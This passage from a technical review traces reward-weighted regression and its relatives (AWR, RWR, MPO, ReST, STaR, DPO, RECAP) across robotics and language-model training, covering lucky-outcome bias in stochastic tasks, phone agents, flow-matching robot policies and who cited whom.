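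An entropy bonus is more direct but less selective. Zhu and colleagues show that it lowers the probability of confident tokens, including correct ones, and raises the probability of implausible tokens simply because they are rare. Lost variety is also hard to restore. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts.

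A KL penalty towards the original model did not help in their tests either. With a coefficient of 0.001, it left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The order of the two models in the divergence may explain why the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), protects variety so weakly, though not why it made pass@128 worse. Dropping an answer that the original model gave 1% of the time adds only 0.01 nats to this penalty. In the opposite order, which MPO and PMPO use, cutting that answer's probability to one in a million adds about 0.08 nats, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

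*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) instead changes what training rewards. Its method maximises the expected best reward among K answers, so an answer earns credit only for how much it beats the best of K − 1 others. With right-or-wrong rewards and K = 8, a correct answer earns credit in fewer than 1% of cases if the model solves the problem half the time, but in 87% of cases if the model solves it only 2% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on rare successes instead of sharpening answers to easy problems. The method also subtracts a baseline to make the gradient less noisy. It outperformed GRPO and an entropy-based method on five sets of mathematics problems, but it still needs at least one success among its samples.

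## Tasks of many steps, for software agents and robots

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the only randomness is in the tokens it samples. A checker always gives the same text the same score, so a high score reflects the answer. An agent that orders something online also depends on things it does not control, such as whether a page loads or an advertisement covers a button, and a laundry robot depends on how the shirt falls. In such tasks a rollout can score well because its actions were good or because it was lucky, and refitting the policy to the best rollouts trains it to imitate the actions in both cases.

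### Imitating luck

Suppose a policy chooses equally often between a safe action that always earns a reward of 0.8 and a risky one that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. A filter that keeps only perfect scores discards every safe action, no matter how many samples there are. The refitted policy therefore always takes the risky action, and its mean reward falls from 0.65 to 0.50.

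| Weight | Probability of the safe action | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (old policy) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 1 if the return is 1, else 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 if the return is at least 0.8, else 0 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Observed return | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| exp(observed return/η), η = 1 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| exp(observed return/η), η = 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| exp(expected return/η), η = 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Exponential weights on observed returns favour the gamble once η is below about 0.3. Subtracting V(s), as AWR does, doesn't change this, because it lowers both actions' returns by the same amount. Weighting each action by its expected return, estimated with a learned Q-function, fixes the problem, as in CRR's example of the two levers.

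If every rollout either succeeds or fails, luck cannot reverse the preference in this way. The average weight of an action is then its probability of success, which is why Russo could prove that imitating successes never lowers the success rate. Luck still adds noise to small samples and makes each round less effective.

### Asking for a high return

Return-conditioned learning trains on all the rollouts and labels each one with its return g. The network learns which actions people or earlier policies took in a situation when they went on to earn g, and at run time the user asks for a high g. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which uses the same type of network as a language model. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, wrote the exact solution as

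π_new(a|s) = π_old(a|s) · P(g|s,a) / P(g|s)

This also reweights the old policy, weighting each action by how often it led to exactly the requested return. In the example above, requesting a return of 1 always selects the gamble and requesting 0.8 always selects the safe action, so the user has to know which return to request.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also bounded the gap between the requested return and the one the policy earns. Let δ be the chance that the environment departs from its usual behaviour at any step, α the chance that the old policy earns the requested return, and H the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If the request falls by each reward already collected, the gap is at most

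δ · (1/α + 2) · H²

The gap is zero in a deterministic environment. With δ = 0.001, ten steps and a requested return that one rollout in ten achieves, the gap is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one rollout in a thousand achieves the requested return, the bound is above the maximum possible gap of 10 and is therefore uninformative.

Sometimes no request can make the policy choose the best action reliably. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and the old policy takes the better one only 10% of the time. Each action then supplies half of the successes, so a policy asked for success takes each action half the time. Its success rate rises from 18% to 50%, while always taking the better action would give 90%. This is one round of RWR. A second round with new samples would reach 82%, but a fixed dataset doesn't provide them.

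High returns can be too rare to learn from even when the task involves no chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic task of H steps in which the number of rollouts needed grows as 10 to the power of H/2. Return-conditioned learning also cannot generally join the good first half of one rollout to the good second half of another, whereas a method that learns a Q-function can, because it learns from single steps. Imitating the top few per cent of rollouts requires about as much data as return-conditioning does.

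In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested the problem on three tasks they built to involve chance. In the simplest, one action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 1 half the time but has an average reward of -2.5. The table shows each method's best score, where 1 is the highest average any policy can reach.

| Task | Return-conditioned | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
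| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Both alternatives replace the observed return with a learned estimate of the expected return. CQL, or conservative Q-learning, trains a cautious Q-function. ESPER, proposed by Paster and colleagues, sorts rollouts into groups that reflect the agent's behaviour but not chance outcomes, and labels each rollout with its group's average return. MPO, AWAC, CRR and implicit Q-learning also use a learned Q-function. CQL's score at Connect Four shows that a learned value can be wrong, and an inaccurate estimate may do more harm than the luck it removes.

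Paster and colleagues point out that the usual benchmarks, simulated walking and Atari games, are almost deterministic, so they hide this weakness.

### Agents on phones

The problem returned when language models began to operate software. In *DigiRL*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to use Android phones. The model looked at screenshots and tapped, swiped and typed to carry out instructions such as searching a shop's website for a headset and selecting the first result. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a reward of 1 if it judged the task complete and 0 if not, with an average error of 2.8% against human judgement.

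Pop-ups, login requests and pages that failed to load affected the outcome. The websites also kept changing. Bai and colleagues trained a policy in the first three days of June and then froze it. Its success rate fell over tests from 7 to 11 June, but continued training prevented the decline.

DigiRL starts from AWR but replaces the exponential weights with a filter, so there is no temperature to tune. One value network estimates the chance of success from the instruction alone, and training favours successes on tasks where this chance was low. Another estimates V(s) from the current screen. For every step h before the last, the advantage is

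A = λ^(H−h) · r + (1 − λ^(H−h) · r) · ( V(s′) − V(s) )

where r is the final reward, s′ is the next screen and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The program imitates only steps whose advantage exceeds 1/H.

Suppose λ is 0.5, H is 10 and the rollout succeeds five steps after the one being scored. If that step raises the estimated chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, its advantage is 0.225 and the program keeps it. If it leaves the estimate unchanged, its advantage is 0.03 and the program discards it, even though the rollout succeeded. The observed result has more weight in the advantage near the end of the rollout.

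Bai and colleagues compared DigiRL with filtered behaviour cloning on 96 unseen instructions from each of two sets. Both methods used about 1,500 rollouts.

| Training | Method | General tasks | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations only | Imitation | 14.6% | 17.7% |
| Fixed dataset | Filtered behaviour cloning | 50.7% | 45.8% |
| Fixed dataset | DigiRL | 62.8% | 45.8% |
| Fixed dataset, then new rollouts | Filtered behaviour cloning | 61.5% | 57.8% |
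| Fixed dataset, then new rollouts | DigiRL | 71.9% | 67.2% |

Most of the improvement over human demonstrations came simply from imitating the agent's own successes. DigiRL added about ten points when it could collect new rollouts, but several changes contributed to that gain. In the ablations, step-level advantages improved efficiency by 12%, and favouring successes on hard tasks sped up learning by about 25%. The filter performed about as well as exponential weights with a carefully tuned temperature, so better estimates of the advantage mattered more than the shape of the weighting function.

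### Credit for each step

Much recent agent training uses GRPO, which gives every action in a rollout the same advantage. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why this becomes unreliable as tasks get longer. An agent might answer a question correctly half the time, but 90% of the time after a good web search. If it succeeds, GRPO still compares the outcome with the average at the start, so it credits each action after the search with an improvement of 50 percentage points, when the chance of success could rise by at most 10. In the paper's experiments, GRPO became unstable in long tasks, while PPO, which learns a value function, was stable but slower.

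Jiang and colleagues use what they call the hindsight distribution. When rewards are either one or zero, it contains the steps from successful rollouts, so it is close to the E-step target in RWR. They show that an ordinary policy gradient compares this distribution with the current policy one action at a time. For language this wastes evidence, because it treats two differently worded questions with the same meaning as unrelated actions.

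The HPO method maps each step to a point in a space where steps with similar meanings lie close together. It then chooses a smooth scoring function that rates steps from successful rollouts as high as possible relative to the agent's steps overall. Because the function is smooth, a step that was in a successful rollout only by luck gets a score close to those of similar steps from failed rollouts. HPO adds these scores to the usual advantage of the whole rollout and follows a policy gradient. This made training less noisy and more stable than with existing methods.

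*Beyond Syntax* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) kept DigiRL's filtered form of AWR for phone agents and added a reward for the immediate effect of each step. A language model predicts how the agent's action and a teacher model's action would each change the screen, and the reward is higher when the two effects are similar, so cutting a piece of text can count as much as deleting it. This reward depends on the teacher and the predictions, but not on whether a later page loads.

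AWR has also been used to train a conversational model to ask for missing information. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of real requests that lacked important information. For training, they first built a graph of possible conversations. At each point, a stronger model, GLM-5.1, was given the missing information and proposed several questions, which a simulated user answered. Conversations that had uncovered the same facts led to the same point in the graph.

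Each question's reward combines the number of facts it uncovers with the average final result over several continuations through the graph. Averaging makes the reward depend less on one lucky conversation. Zhang and colleagues standardise the rewards of the questions at each point, as in GRPO, and fit the policy with weights of exp(A/η). They call the method DialogGRPO, but the update is AWR. The method needs no simulated user during training. The trained 27-billion-parameter model drew out missing information on over 88% of vague requests and did not ask needless questions when the request was complete.

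Because all the weights are positive, the policy imitates every question that GLM-5.1 proposed, although Zhang and colleagues write that it learns from the advantages and not by distillation from GLM-5.1. It imitates even the useless questions, which they call negative examples. At η = 1, a question one standard deviation below average has a weight of 0.37, and a question one standard deviation above average has a weight of 2.7.

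### Weights for flow-matching robots

Robot developers, much like language model developers, now train a large model by imitation and then improve it with reinforcement learning. The robot models are called vision-language-action models, or VLAs, because they turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a weakness in the imitation stage. If a demonstrator makes a useful movement 10% of the time and the situation occurs five times in the data, there is a 59% chance that the movement never appears. Exact imitation then gives it a probability of zero, which no later reweighting can raise. Their method trains the model to vary its actions more where demonstrations are scarce. This made later reinforcement learning more efficient in simulation and on physical robots without making the starting policy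 worse.

Many VLAs generate movements by flow matching. The model starts with random noise z and moves it step by step along learned directions until it becomes an action a, usually a short sequence of arm movements. For training, the program picks a point x on the straight line between z and a recorded action, at a fraction u of the way. The network v learns the direction from one to the other by minimising

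loss = w · ‖ v(x, u, s) − (a − z) ‖²

When w = 1, this is ordinary imitation. Reward-weighted flow matching sets w to exp(return/η) or another positive weight. Its exact solution multiplies the old probability of each action by w, as in any other weighted refit.

The method is attractive because its loss never uses the probability of an action. A flow model can produce an action easily, but calculating the action's probability requires running the flow backwards and measuring at every small step how much it spreads nearby points apart. PPO and GRPO need these probabilities for their importance weights.

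*Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* proves that N rounds multiply the original distribution by w to the power of N, so the model ends up producing only the sample with the highest reward, which is a failure for an image generator. To prevent this, the paper adds a penalty on the Wasserstein distance from the pretrained model, which measures how far probability must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. It uses this distance because the KL divergence would again require probabilities.

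In *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies*, Pfrommer, Huang and Sojoudi (2025) treat the same collapse as desirable, since a robot needs only one good trajectory in each situation. Weighting alone would limit the robot to trajectories the demonstrator might have produced, so they add random variations to the movements. On simulated unicycle tasks, reward-weighted flow matching clearly improved on imitation. A version of GRPO with a learned reward model did better still, generally cutting the cost by 50–85% compared with imitation.

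Whether collapse is harmless also depends on whether rewards vary by chance, because the proof assumes that each sample has one fixed reward. If the outcome varies, repeated weighting converges to the action with the highest average weight, which may be a gamble. In the example at the start of this section, each round at η = 0.2 multiplies the odds of gambling by 1.37, so after ten rounds the gamble is 23 times as likely as the safe action.

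Weighted regression is no longer the only practical option for flow models. *JKO-GRPO* (2026) describes Flow-GRPO, which adds randomness along the path from noise to action. This keeps the distribution at each point of the path the same but gives each small step a probability that is easy to compute, so GRPO can use it. FPO estimates the probability ratio from the change in the flow-matching loss, according to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many methods for flow and diffusion models share a target, the pretrained model with exponential weights.

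### RECAP and the advantage as a label

The robotics company Physical Intelligence considered AWR for its VLA and chose return-conditioned learning with a learned advantage. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, call the method RECAP. One round works as follows:

1. Run the robot, record whether each attempt succeeds, and let a person take over to correct some mistakes.
2. Train a value network on all the data to predict how many steps remain until success.
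3. Compute each action's advantage from the next few rewards and the change in predicted value.
4. Add the words "Advantage: positive" to the model's input if the advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" if not. Human corrections always count as positive.
5. Train the model by imitation on everything, then run it with the positive label.

Replacing the return with an advantage removes most of the luck, though not the luck in those next few steps. With exact training, the policy under the positive label is the same as one fitted only to the positive actions, so in theory RECAP is filtered behaviour cloning. In practice the network also learns from the negative actions, which a filter discards. Amin and colleagues rejected AWR because it discards much of the data or gives it very little weight. They objected to policy gradients because a flow model's probabilities are hard to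 compute.

RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks a robot successfully completed per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. In a stricter test, it had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, and it succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts each. Training restarts from the pretrained model each round to avoid drift, as in STaR and ReST-EM.

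Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with AWR and PPO on folding T-shirts and shorts, using the same robot data. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but folded much more slowly, and both AWR and PPO completed far fewer tasks per hour than RECAP. The test slightly favoured AWR and PPO, because the data came from RECAP's own improving policies. But AWR started from a model pretrained by plain imitation, while RECAP's model had learned from advantage labels throughout pretraining. Because of this difference, and because only one task was tested, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from AWR's weighting.

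Failures can also help without retraining. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared robot policies' internal activations in successful and failed attempts, then shifted the activations towards the successful pattern while the robot was acting. The policies included π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. With 15 rollouts per task, shifting the activations worked better than supervised fine-tuning on the same rollouts.

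### Choosing which frames to load

Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, combined AWR with RECAP's labels for a garment-folding competition, the LeHome Challenge. A frame is one moment of a recorded attempt, with images from three cameras. Instead of multiplying each frame's loss by a weight, the program loads frame i with a probability proportional to

exp( clip(A_i, −2, 2) )

A frame at the upper limit is 55 times as likely to appear in a batch as one at the lower limit. On average, sampling this way is the same as weighting the loss, but the program rarely decodes images that would have had almost no effect, and it fills each batch mostly with useful actions.

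The same network also predicts whether the attempt will succeed, and Larchenko uses these predictions to estimate the advantages. The predictions would become too optimistic if the network trained mostly on good frames, so Larchenko uses importance weights to correct for the uneven sampling when training the predictions, but not when training the actions.

Larchenko gives another reason to prefer positive weights for robots. Sensible movements are a tiny part of all the movements a model could produce, so pushing it away from a bad one will usually lead to another bad one. In a language model, by contrast, the next most likely tokens are often reasonable. Larchenko calls the preference a subjective bet and accepts that the robot will discover little beyond what it already does.

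The entry placed first among 62 teams in the simulated round, with a success rate of 79.6%, and second in the final on physical robots. Larchenko ran few formal ablations, so the result shows that the combination works but not how much AWR contributed. Continuous training sometimes settled into a poor local optimum. Larchenko escaped by going back to a model from several days earlier and training it on all the data collected since, including rollouts from later models.

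## Citations, people and independent discovery

Robot researchers such as Larchenko still call the method AWR, while most language model researchers use similar updates under other names. Reference lists and publication records help show whether the language model researchers took the method from robotics or found it on their own.

### Five reference lists

A method counts as transferred if its paper builds on the earlier work, and as rediscovered if its paper presents the same update without building on that work. The table shows which of five earlier works each of five language model papers cites: Dayan and Hinton's 1997 paper and the original papers on RWR, REPS, MPO and AWR.

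| Method | Year | Which of the five it cites | What the citation is for | Other origins it names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 2022 | None | – | Expert iteration, policy gradients |
| RAFT | 2023 | None | – | Best-of-K sampling, theory of offline learning |
| DPO | 2023 | RWR and AWR | The exponential formula for the best policy | RLHF with a KL penalty, distribution matching |
| ReST | 2023 | None, though it cites V-MPO | One of several alternative training losses | Self-training, batch reinforcement learning, expert iteration |
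| ReST-EM | 2023 | Dayan and Hinton, and RWR | The derivation (Dayan and Hinton) and a special case (RWR) | ReST, expert iteration, semantic parsing |

Only four of the 25 possible citations appear, and none is to REPS or MPO. In DPO, Rafailov and colleagues cite RWR, AWR and two papers on distribution matching for the policy that maximises reward under a KL penalty. But RWR had no KL penalty, and AWR's derivation resembles the earlier one in REPS. DPO therefore credits robotics for the formula but omits REPS, the first paper in that field to connect it to a KL limit.

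Two other papers make the connection to robotics explicit. Zhu and colleagues compared APA with AWR, and Qin and Springenberg used RWR to explain ordinary fine-tuning on filtered data.

### Ideas and later explanations

A citation can also be added after a method already works. For DPO, the paper's description of what each author did is better evidence than its reference list. Archit Sharma "initiated the discussion on using weighted regression methods as an alternative to PPO" and wrote the first analysis connecting DPO with weighted regression. Rafailov then derived the DPO objective. Weighted regression was therefore part of the project's starting point, so DPO counts as a transfer even though its final loss compares pairs of answers.

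Singh and colleagues took the derivation of ReST-EM from Dayan and Hinton, but they describe the algorithm as a simplified version of ReST. The ReST paper cites neither Dayan and Hinton nor RWR. Language model researchers were therefore using the procedure before they connected it to the older theory.

STaR is the clearest rediscovery of RWR. Zelikman and colleagues began with the policy gradient for a reward of one if the final answer is right and zero otherwise. Failed solutions contribute nothing to this gradient, so STaR drops them and takes many gradient steps on the rest. The paper cites PPO as an example of reusing a batch this way. Many steps on the same positively weighted samples amount to a weighted refit, so STaR is RWR with weights of one and zero, except that it uses the model's most likely solution instead of a random sample. Zelikman and colleagues called for closer study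 of the link between STaR and reinforcement learning, and Singh and colleagues provided much of that link the following year.

Dong and colleagues also repeated an argument from robotics to explain the direction of RAFT's optional KL penalty. They note that this direction keeps the new model from producing answers that the original model cannot produce. Deisenroth and colleagues had defended the same direction in REPS because it keeps a robot within the range of its old data. Dong and colleagues cite Ziegler and colleagues for the penalty, so they found it in the language model literature.

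A missing citation does not prove that researchers were unaware of the earlier work. Caglar Gulcehre and Nando de Freitas co-wrote both the ReST paper and the earlier paper on critic regularized regression (CRR), which has a similar yes-or-no filter, yet the ReST paper does not cite CRR. Authors choose references for the readers they expect, and this paper was about translation.

### Researchers who worked in both fields

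Some of the researchers who developed these methods for robot learning later applied the same mathematics to language models. MPO's first two authors, Abbas Abdolmaleki and Jost Tobias Springenberg, also worked on V-MPO and later on PMPO, which applied the same EM argument to a language model as well as to robot data. Nicolas Heess and Martin Riedmiller also worked on both MPO and PMPO. Springenberg and Chongli Qin then wrote the paper on importance-weighted SFT.

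The ReST team had a similar background in offline learning. Gulcehre, Tom Le Paine and Srivatsan Srinivasan had worked on the StarCraft II study in which methods based on Q-values failed to beat imitation. Gulcehre and colleagues cite that study to explain why Q-learning also failed in their translation experiments. They also thank Bilal Piot, later the second author of the PMPO paper, for comments on a draft.

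Aviral Kumar and Sergey Levine co-wrote AWR at Berkeley with two others. Both later worked on DigiRL, which adapts AWR to phone agents. Kumar also worked with Setlur and colleagues on the study that connected DPO on single reasoning steps with advantage weighting. Levine helped develop RECAP for robots.

The connection with Stanford is older than DPO. In 2020 Eric Mitchell, Rafael Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, three of DPO's six authors, wrote *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Advantage Weighting* with Levine and Xue Bin Peng, AWR's first author. The three had therefore already published on weighted regression by the time Sharma's suggestion reached them.

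Nicolas Le Roux started from PoWER. In *Efficient Iterative Policy Optimization* (2016), Le Roux improved a policy by maximising a series of lower bounds like PoWER's and extended them to negative rewards. In 2023 Le Roux co-wrote a paper that used EM to find better prompts for language models, a method that Singh and colleagues compare to RAFT. In TOPR (2025), Le Roux and colleagues again had to make negative rewards safe, this time for a language model's failed answers.

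Shared authors show that a team knew the earlier work, but they don't show that the team used it. Avi Singh and John Co-Reyes, two of the three leaders of the ReST-EM project, had published with Levine at Berkeley, yet the ReST-EM paper doesn't cite AWR. STaR and RAFT, two of the earliest methods in the table, came from people with backgrounds outside robotics. Wei Xiong, who co-wrote RAFT, had worked on the theory of offline learning, and the paper uses that theory to argue for collecting new samples. Apart from DPO, most of the language model work by researchers from robotics appeared after these early methods.

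### Programs that nobody wrote down

Some of the closest ancestors of filtered fine-tuning come from semantic parsing, the task of translating a question into a program to run on a database. Writing correct programs for thousands of questions is expensive, so researchers often had only the questions and their answers, and the model had to find the programs itself.

*Neural Symbolic Machines* (Liang, Berant and colleagues, 2016) used iterative maximum likelihood as part of its training. The model proposes programs, the computer runs them, and training raises the probability of those that return the right answer. Singh and colleagues describe this as a reward-weighted log-likelihood on data the model collected itself, so the update is the same as in ReST-EM.

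The derivation needs no reinforcement learning. If z is the unknown program and y the known answer, the probability of the answer is

p(y|x) = Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

The E-step of ordinary EM computes how likely each program is, given the answer. Since each program either returns the answer or doesn't, the E-step keeps the programs that do and rescales their probabilities. Anyone who knew EM from statistics could therefore arrive at filtered fine-tuning without reading the robot learning literature. Zelikman and colleagues use this formula in the STaR paper, with written reasoning in place of the program.

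Semantic parsing researchers also ran into the problem of programs that return the right answer for the wrong reasons. Suppose a parser gives a probability of 0.10 to the correct program and 0.05 to a wrong one that happens to return the same answer. After the E-step, a third of the training weight is on the wrong program. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem. Its first author, Rishabh Agarwal, later led the ReST-EM project with Singh and Co-Reyes, so semantic parsing is a documented source for ReST-EM. None of the other four papers in the table cites Agarwal's paper or *Neural Symbolic Machines*.

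Singh and colleagues describe two ways ReST-EM differs from the earlier method, iterative maximum likelihood. The earlier method draws new samples for each small batch, which takes a lot of compute with a large model, whereas ReST-EM collects a large dataset first. The earlier method also continues from the latest model, which can drift far from the pretrained one and lose its other abilities, so ReST-EM restarts from the base model in each round.

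### Rewarding near misses in translation

Reward-augmented maximum likelihood (RAML) came from speech recognition and machine translation. Mohammad Norouzi and colleagues introduced it in 2016 to deal with a weakness of ordinary training, which treats every output that differs from the human reference as equally wrong. RAML instead trains on outputs y drawn from

q(y|y*) ∝ exp( r(y,y*) / η )

where y* is the human reference and r measures how similar the two are. If r is minus the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, at η = 0.5 an output one edit away gets 0.14 times the weight of the reference, and one two edits away gets 0.02 times the weight.

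RAML uses the same weights as RWR, but multiplies them by a uniform distribution over outputs instead of the old policy. It can therefore create samples by editing the reference, without running the model. This is efficient, but RAML needs a human reference for every input and cannot find a good answer that is very different from that reference. It also has no loop in which a better model generates better data.

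Singh and colleagues write that Norouzi and colleagues built on RWR in RAML. If so, RAML did not bypass robotics, and weighted regression had reached language processing by 2016, six years before STaR. Norouzi and his RAML co-author Dale Schuurmans also worked with Agarwal on the 2019 semantic parsing paper. Shared authors therefore link RAML to ReST-EM in a chain, and Singh and colleagues cite works along all of it. STaR, RAFT, DPO and ReST do not cite RAML.

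### Search, elites and the best of K

Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration for STaR. Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). A neural network, the apprentice, suggests moves in a board game. A tree search, the expert, uses these suggestions to look ahead and find better moves. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, which makes the next search stronger.

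The E-step in expert iteration improves on the policy by searching, whereas RWR improves on it by weighting samples. STaR replaces the search with a check of the final answer, which Zelikman and colleagues call a fixed expert. Unlike a tree search, this check cannot construct a better solution than the model proposes, although STaR's hints partly make up for this. Earlier work on formal mathematical proofs, which Zelikman and colleagues cite, had already applied expert iteration to language models.

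STaR, ReST and ReST-EM all cite work on expert iteration, but only ReST-EM cites RWR. This suggests that expert iteration had more direct influence on self-training than robotics did. Expert iteration explains the cycle of generating, selecting and imitating, but not how to weight samples by a graded reward.

RAFT has a different origin. Developers already used a reward model to pick the best of K answers to a user's question, which gave good results but required generating K answers every time. Dong and colleagues trained the model to imitate the selected answers so that it would need to generate only one. This aim is enough to explain the method without any influence from robotics.

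The cross-entropy method is mathematically just as close. Reuven Rubinstein developed it in the 1990s to estimate the probability of rare events, then adapted it to optimisation. It draws samples from a distribution, keeps the best-scoring fraction, called the "elite", refits the distribution to them by maximum likelihood, and repeats. Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT as filtering at a fixed quantile of the current rewards, which is also how the cross-entropy method selects its elite. The main difference is that RAFT selects separately for each prompt and trains a network to generalise across prompts.

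None of the five papers cites work on the cross-entropy method, so resemblance to it alone cannot show where their ideas came from. Drawing samples, keeping the best and refitting the model to them is simple enough for several groups to discover independently, and in 2023 several did so within months of each other. Dong and colleagues describe RRHF, a similar method, as independent work from the same period, and Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT the same way.

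### New names for an old update

The names reflect the readers and problems each group had in mind. "Reinforced self-training" refers to self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels for unlabelled data, an idea that Gulcehre and colleagues trace to 1965. "Reward ranked fine-tuning" describes a change to a procedure that language model developers already used. "Reward-weighted regression" would have been less informative to these readers. Using weights of one and zero amounts to choosing training data, and the model is trained to predict tokens from a vocabulary, which most people call classification, not regression.

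New names also made the literature harder to search. Singh and colleagues use RFT for "rejection sampling fine-tuning", a single round of sampling, filtering and training. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on an agent that uses websites, uses the same initials for "reinforced fine-tuning", a group of methods that includes STaR, ReST, ReST-EM and the rejection sampling method. Finn and Rafailov worked on both *Agent Q* and DPO, so even researchers who knew RWR adopted the newer term.

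The old name has since returned in theoretical work. In their paper on anchored SFT, Zhu and colleagues use what they call the reward-weighted regression framework to connect supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *PriFT* (2026), which presents another method for improving supervised fine-tuning, cites both that paper and the one by Qin and Springenberg.

### The value of a simple method

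AWR's subtitle, "Simple and Scalable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning", promoted its simplicity, and by 2023 the language model papers on RAFT, ReST and DPO all presented simplicity as a main advantage. Simplicity had become more important because PPO needs so much memory with large language models. Conference reviewers rejected the AWR paper, but it became one of the two works on weighted regression that DPO cites.

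Publication in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* may also have helped RAFT. The journal asks reviewers to judge whether the evidence supports the claims and does not require novelty, so a method that combines known steps has a better chance there. But one rejection and one acceptance are little evidence about a whole field, and simple methods did not succeed everywhere. *Agent Q* reports that filtered fine-tuning tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, especially in reasoning, and uses it mostly as a baseline.

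### Whether language models needed the rest

Language model researchers may have left out much of the robotics work because they did not need it. Gulcehre and colleagues provide the best evidence of this. They cited Brandfonbrener and colleagues on the danger of imitating lucky outcomes, but used a filter because translation is deterministic. They also had far more data than a robot can collect, with 100 candidate translations per sentence in one experiment and 16 million samples in all.

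Besides the V-MPO version of ReST, Gulcehre and colleagues tried an offline actor-critic method, Q-learning and the Decision Transformer, but none earned as much reward as plain imitation. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of learning value functions, but their value functions ranked the training translations almost perfectly, with a correlation above 99%. Their other explanation, that a deterministic task leaves little for these methods to improve, fits this result better.

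The case is weaker for limits on how far a policy may move. Gulcehre and colleagues kept human translations in the training data to stop the policy from drifting, and Singh and colleagues restarted from the base model for a similar reason. *Agent Q* describes limiting the number of training rounds as an implicit divergence penalty. These researchers all needed a limit, but used simpler methods than the one in REPS.

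The substitutes may also have been less effective. The V-MPO version of ReST included an explicit KL penalty, which started strong and was gradually reduced almost to zero. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute its good human ratings to the penalty and the value function, which kept the model from overfitting to the reward model. Their argument from determinism does not apply to agents that act on websites, like the one in *Agent Q*.
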